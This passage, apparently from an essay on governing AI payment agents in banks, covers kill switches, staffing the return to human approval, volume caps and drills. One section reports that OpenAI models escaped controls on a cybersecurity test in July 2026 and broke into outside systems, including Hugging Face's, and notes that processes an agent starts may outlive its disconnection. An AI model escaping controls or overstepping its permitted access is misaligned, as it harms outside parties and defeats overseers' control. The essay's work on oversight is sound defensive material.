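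Knight had also responded too narrowly to an earlier warning. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices. It fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. The SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty, far less than Knight's 2012 trading loss.

A payment agent is much slower than a trading system, and the hypothetical agent's caps would limit the damage. But Knight's staff saw the problem within minutes, faster than any of the monitoring methods above would. The firm lacked an automatic stop and a person who knew it was their job to shut the system down.

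### Taking the work back

To demote an agent, an institution needs a way to stop it, people who can do its work, and someone with the authority to decide.

Stopping the agent prevents harm only if the bank acts in time. Srivastava calculates the chance of preventing harm as d × t × c, where d is the chance of detecting a failure, t is the chance of acting in time once the bank has detected it, and c is the chance of containing the harm after acting in time. If the hypothetical bank detects 90% of misdirected payments, acts in time on half of those and recovers the money in 80% of those cases, it prevents only 36% of the losses. If payments leave within seconds, t is zero, and even perfect detection prevents no losses. A two-hour hold on repaired payments could therefore prevent more losses than better detection.

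The bank also has to find the other payments affected by the same mistake. If the agent has stored a wrong bank code for one supplier, stopping the agent today doesn't fix last week's payments. The log should let staff list every payment that used the code, so they can ask the receiving banks to return the money.

Staffing the return to human approval is harder. Approving all 2,000 payments takes the clerk 100 hours a month. If the agent is too unreliable to use at all, repairing them by hand takes 200 hours, at six minutes each. After six months, the bank may have given the clerk other work or not replaced her when she left, and whoever takes over may never have repaired a payment without the agent.

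The bank should therefore limit the agent's volume to what its staff could take back. Suppose it can free up 300 hours a month at short notice. Staff could approve 6,000 payments in that time, but repair only 3,000 by hand. If the agent is handling 10,000 a month, the bank can't switch it off without creating a growing backlog, and managers will be tempted to leave a faulty agent running. A monthly cap of 3,000 would keep demotion possible. The bank could also have staff repair some of the sampled payments by hand instead of checking them, which would keep staff in practice and provide an independent test of the agent.

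The person on duty must be able to stop the agent without asking anyone more senior, even at night. The bank should make clear that nobody will be punished for a false alarm. Restarting the agent should require someone else's signature, preferably from outside the payments department.

### US banks tighten their limits

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the controls on a cybersecurity test and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several large and mid-sized US banks responded by setting up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems, according to a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times. No bank had suffered such an incident.

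The banks are restricting which systems their agents can reach, how long they can run and how much work they can do. Four sources said that banks were reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it had started. Those processes may keep running after the agent is disconnected.

One source also said that banks were testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, because shutting down an agent can disrupt them. This is the most encouraging detail in the report, because a bank with a working backup can use its kill switch with less disruption. But the sources were anonymous, and the report names no bank that has completed such a test or set an error rate that would trigger a shutdown. Most of the changes also address agents that exceed their limits, whereas the hypothetical agent could misdirect 60 payments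 a month without breaking any rule.

A bank can test its plan for withdrawing the permission by requiring human approval for a day while the agent is working properly. Someone outside the payments department would choose the date and tell nobody in advance. The hypothetical agent handles about 95 payments on a working day, which would take the clerk nearly five hours to approve. If the clerk can't log in, has forgotten how to check a bank code or still has 40 payments waiting at six o'clock, the bank would find out before a fault in the agent forces a real withdrawal.
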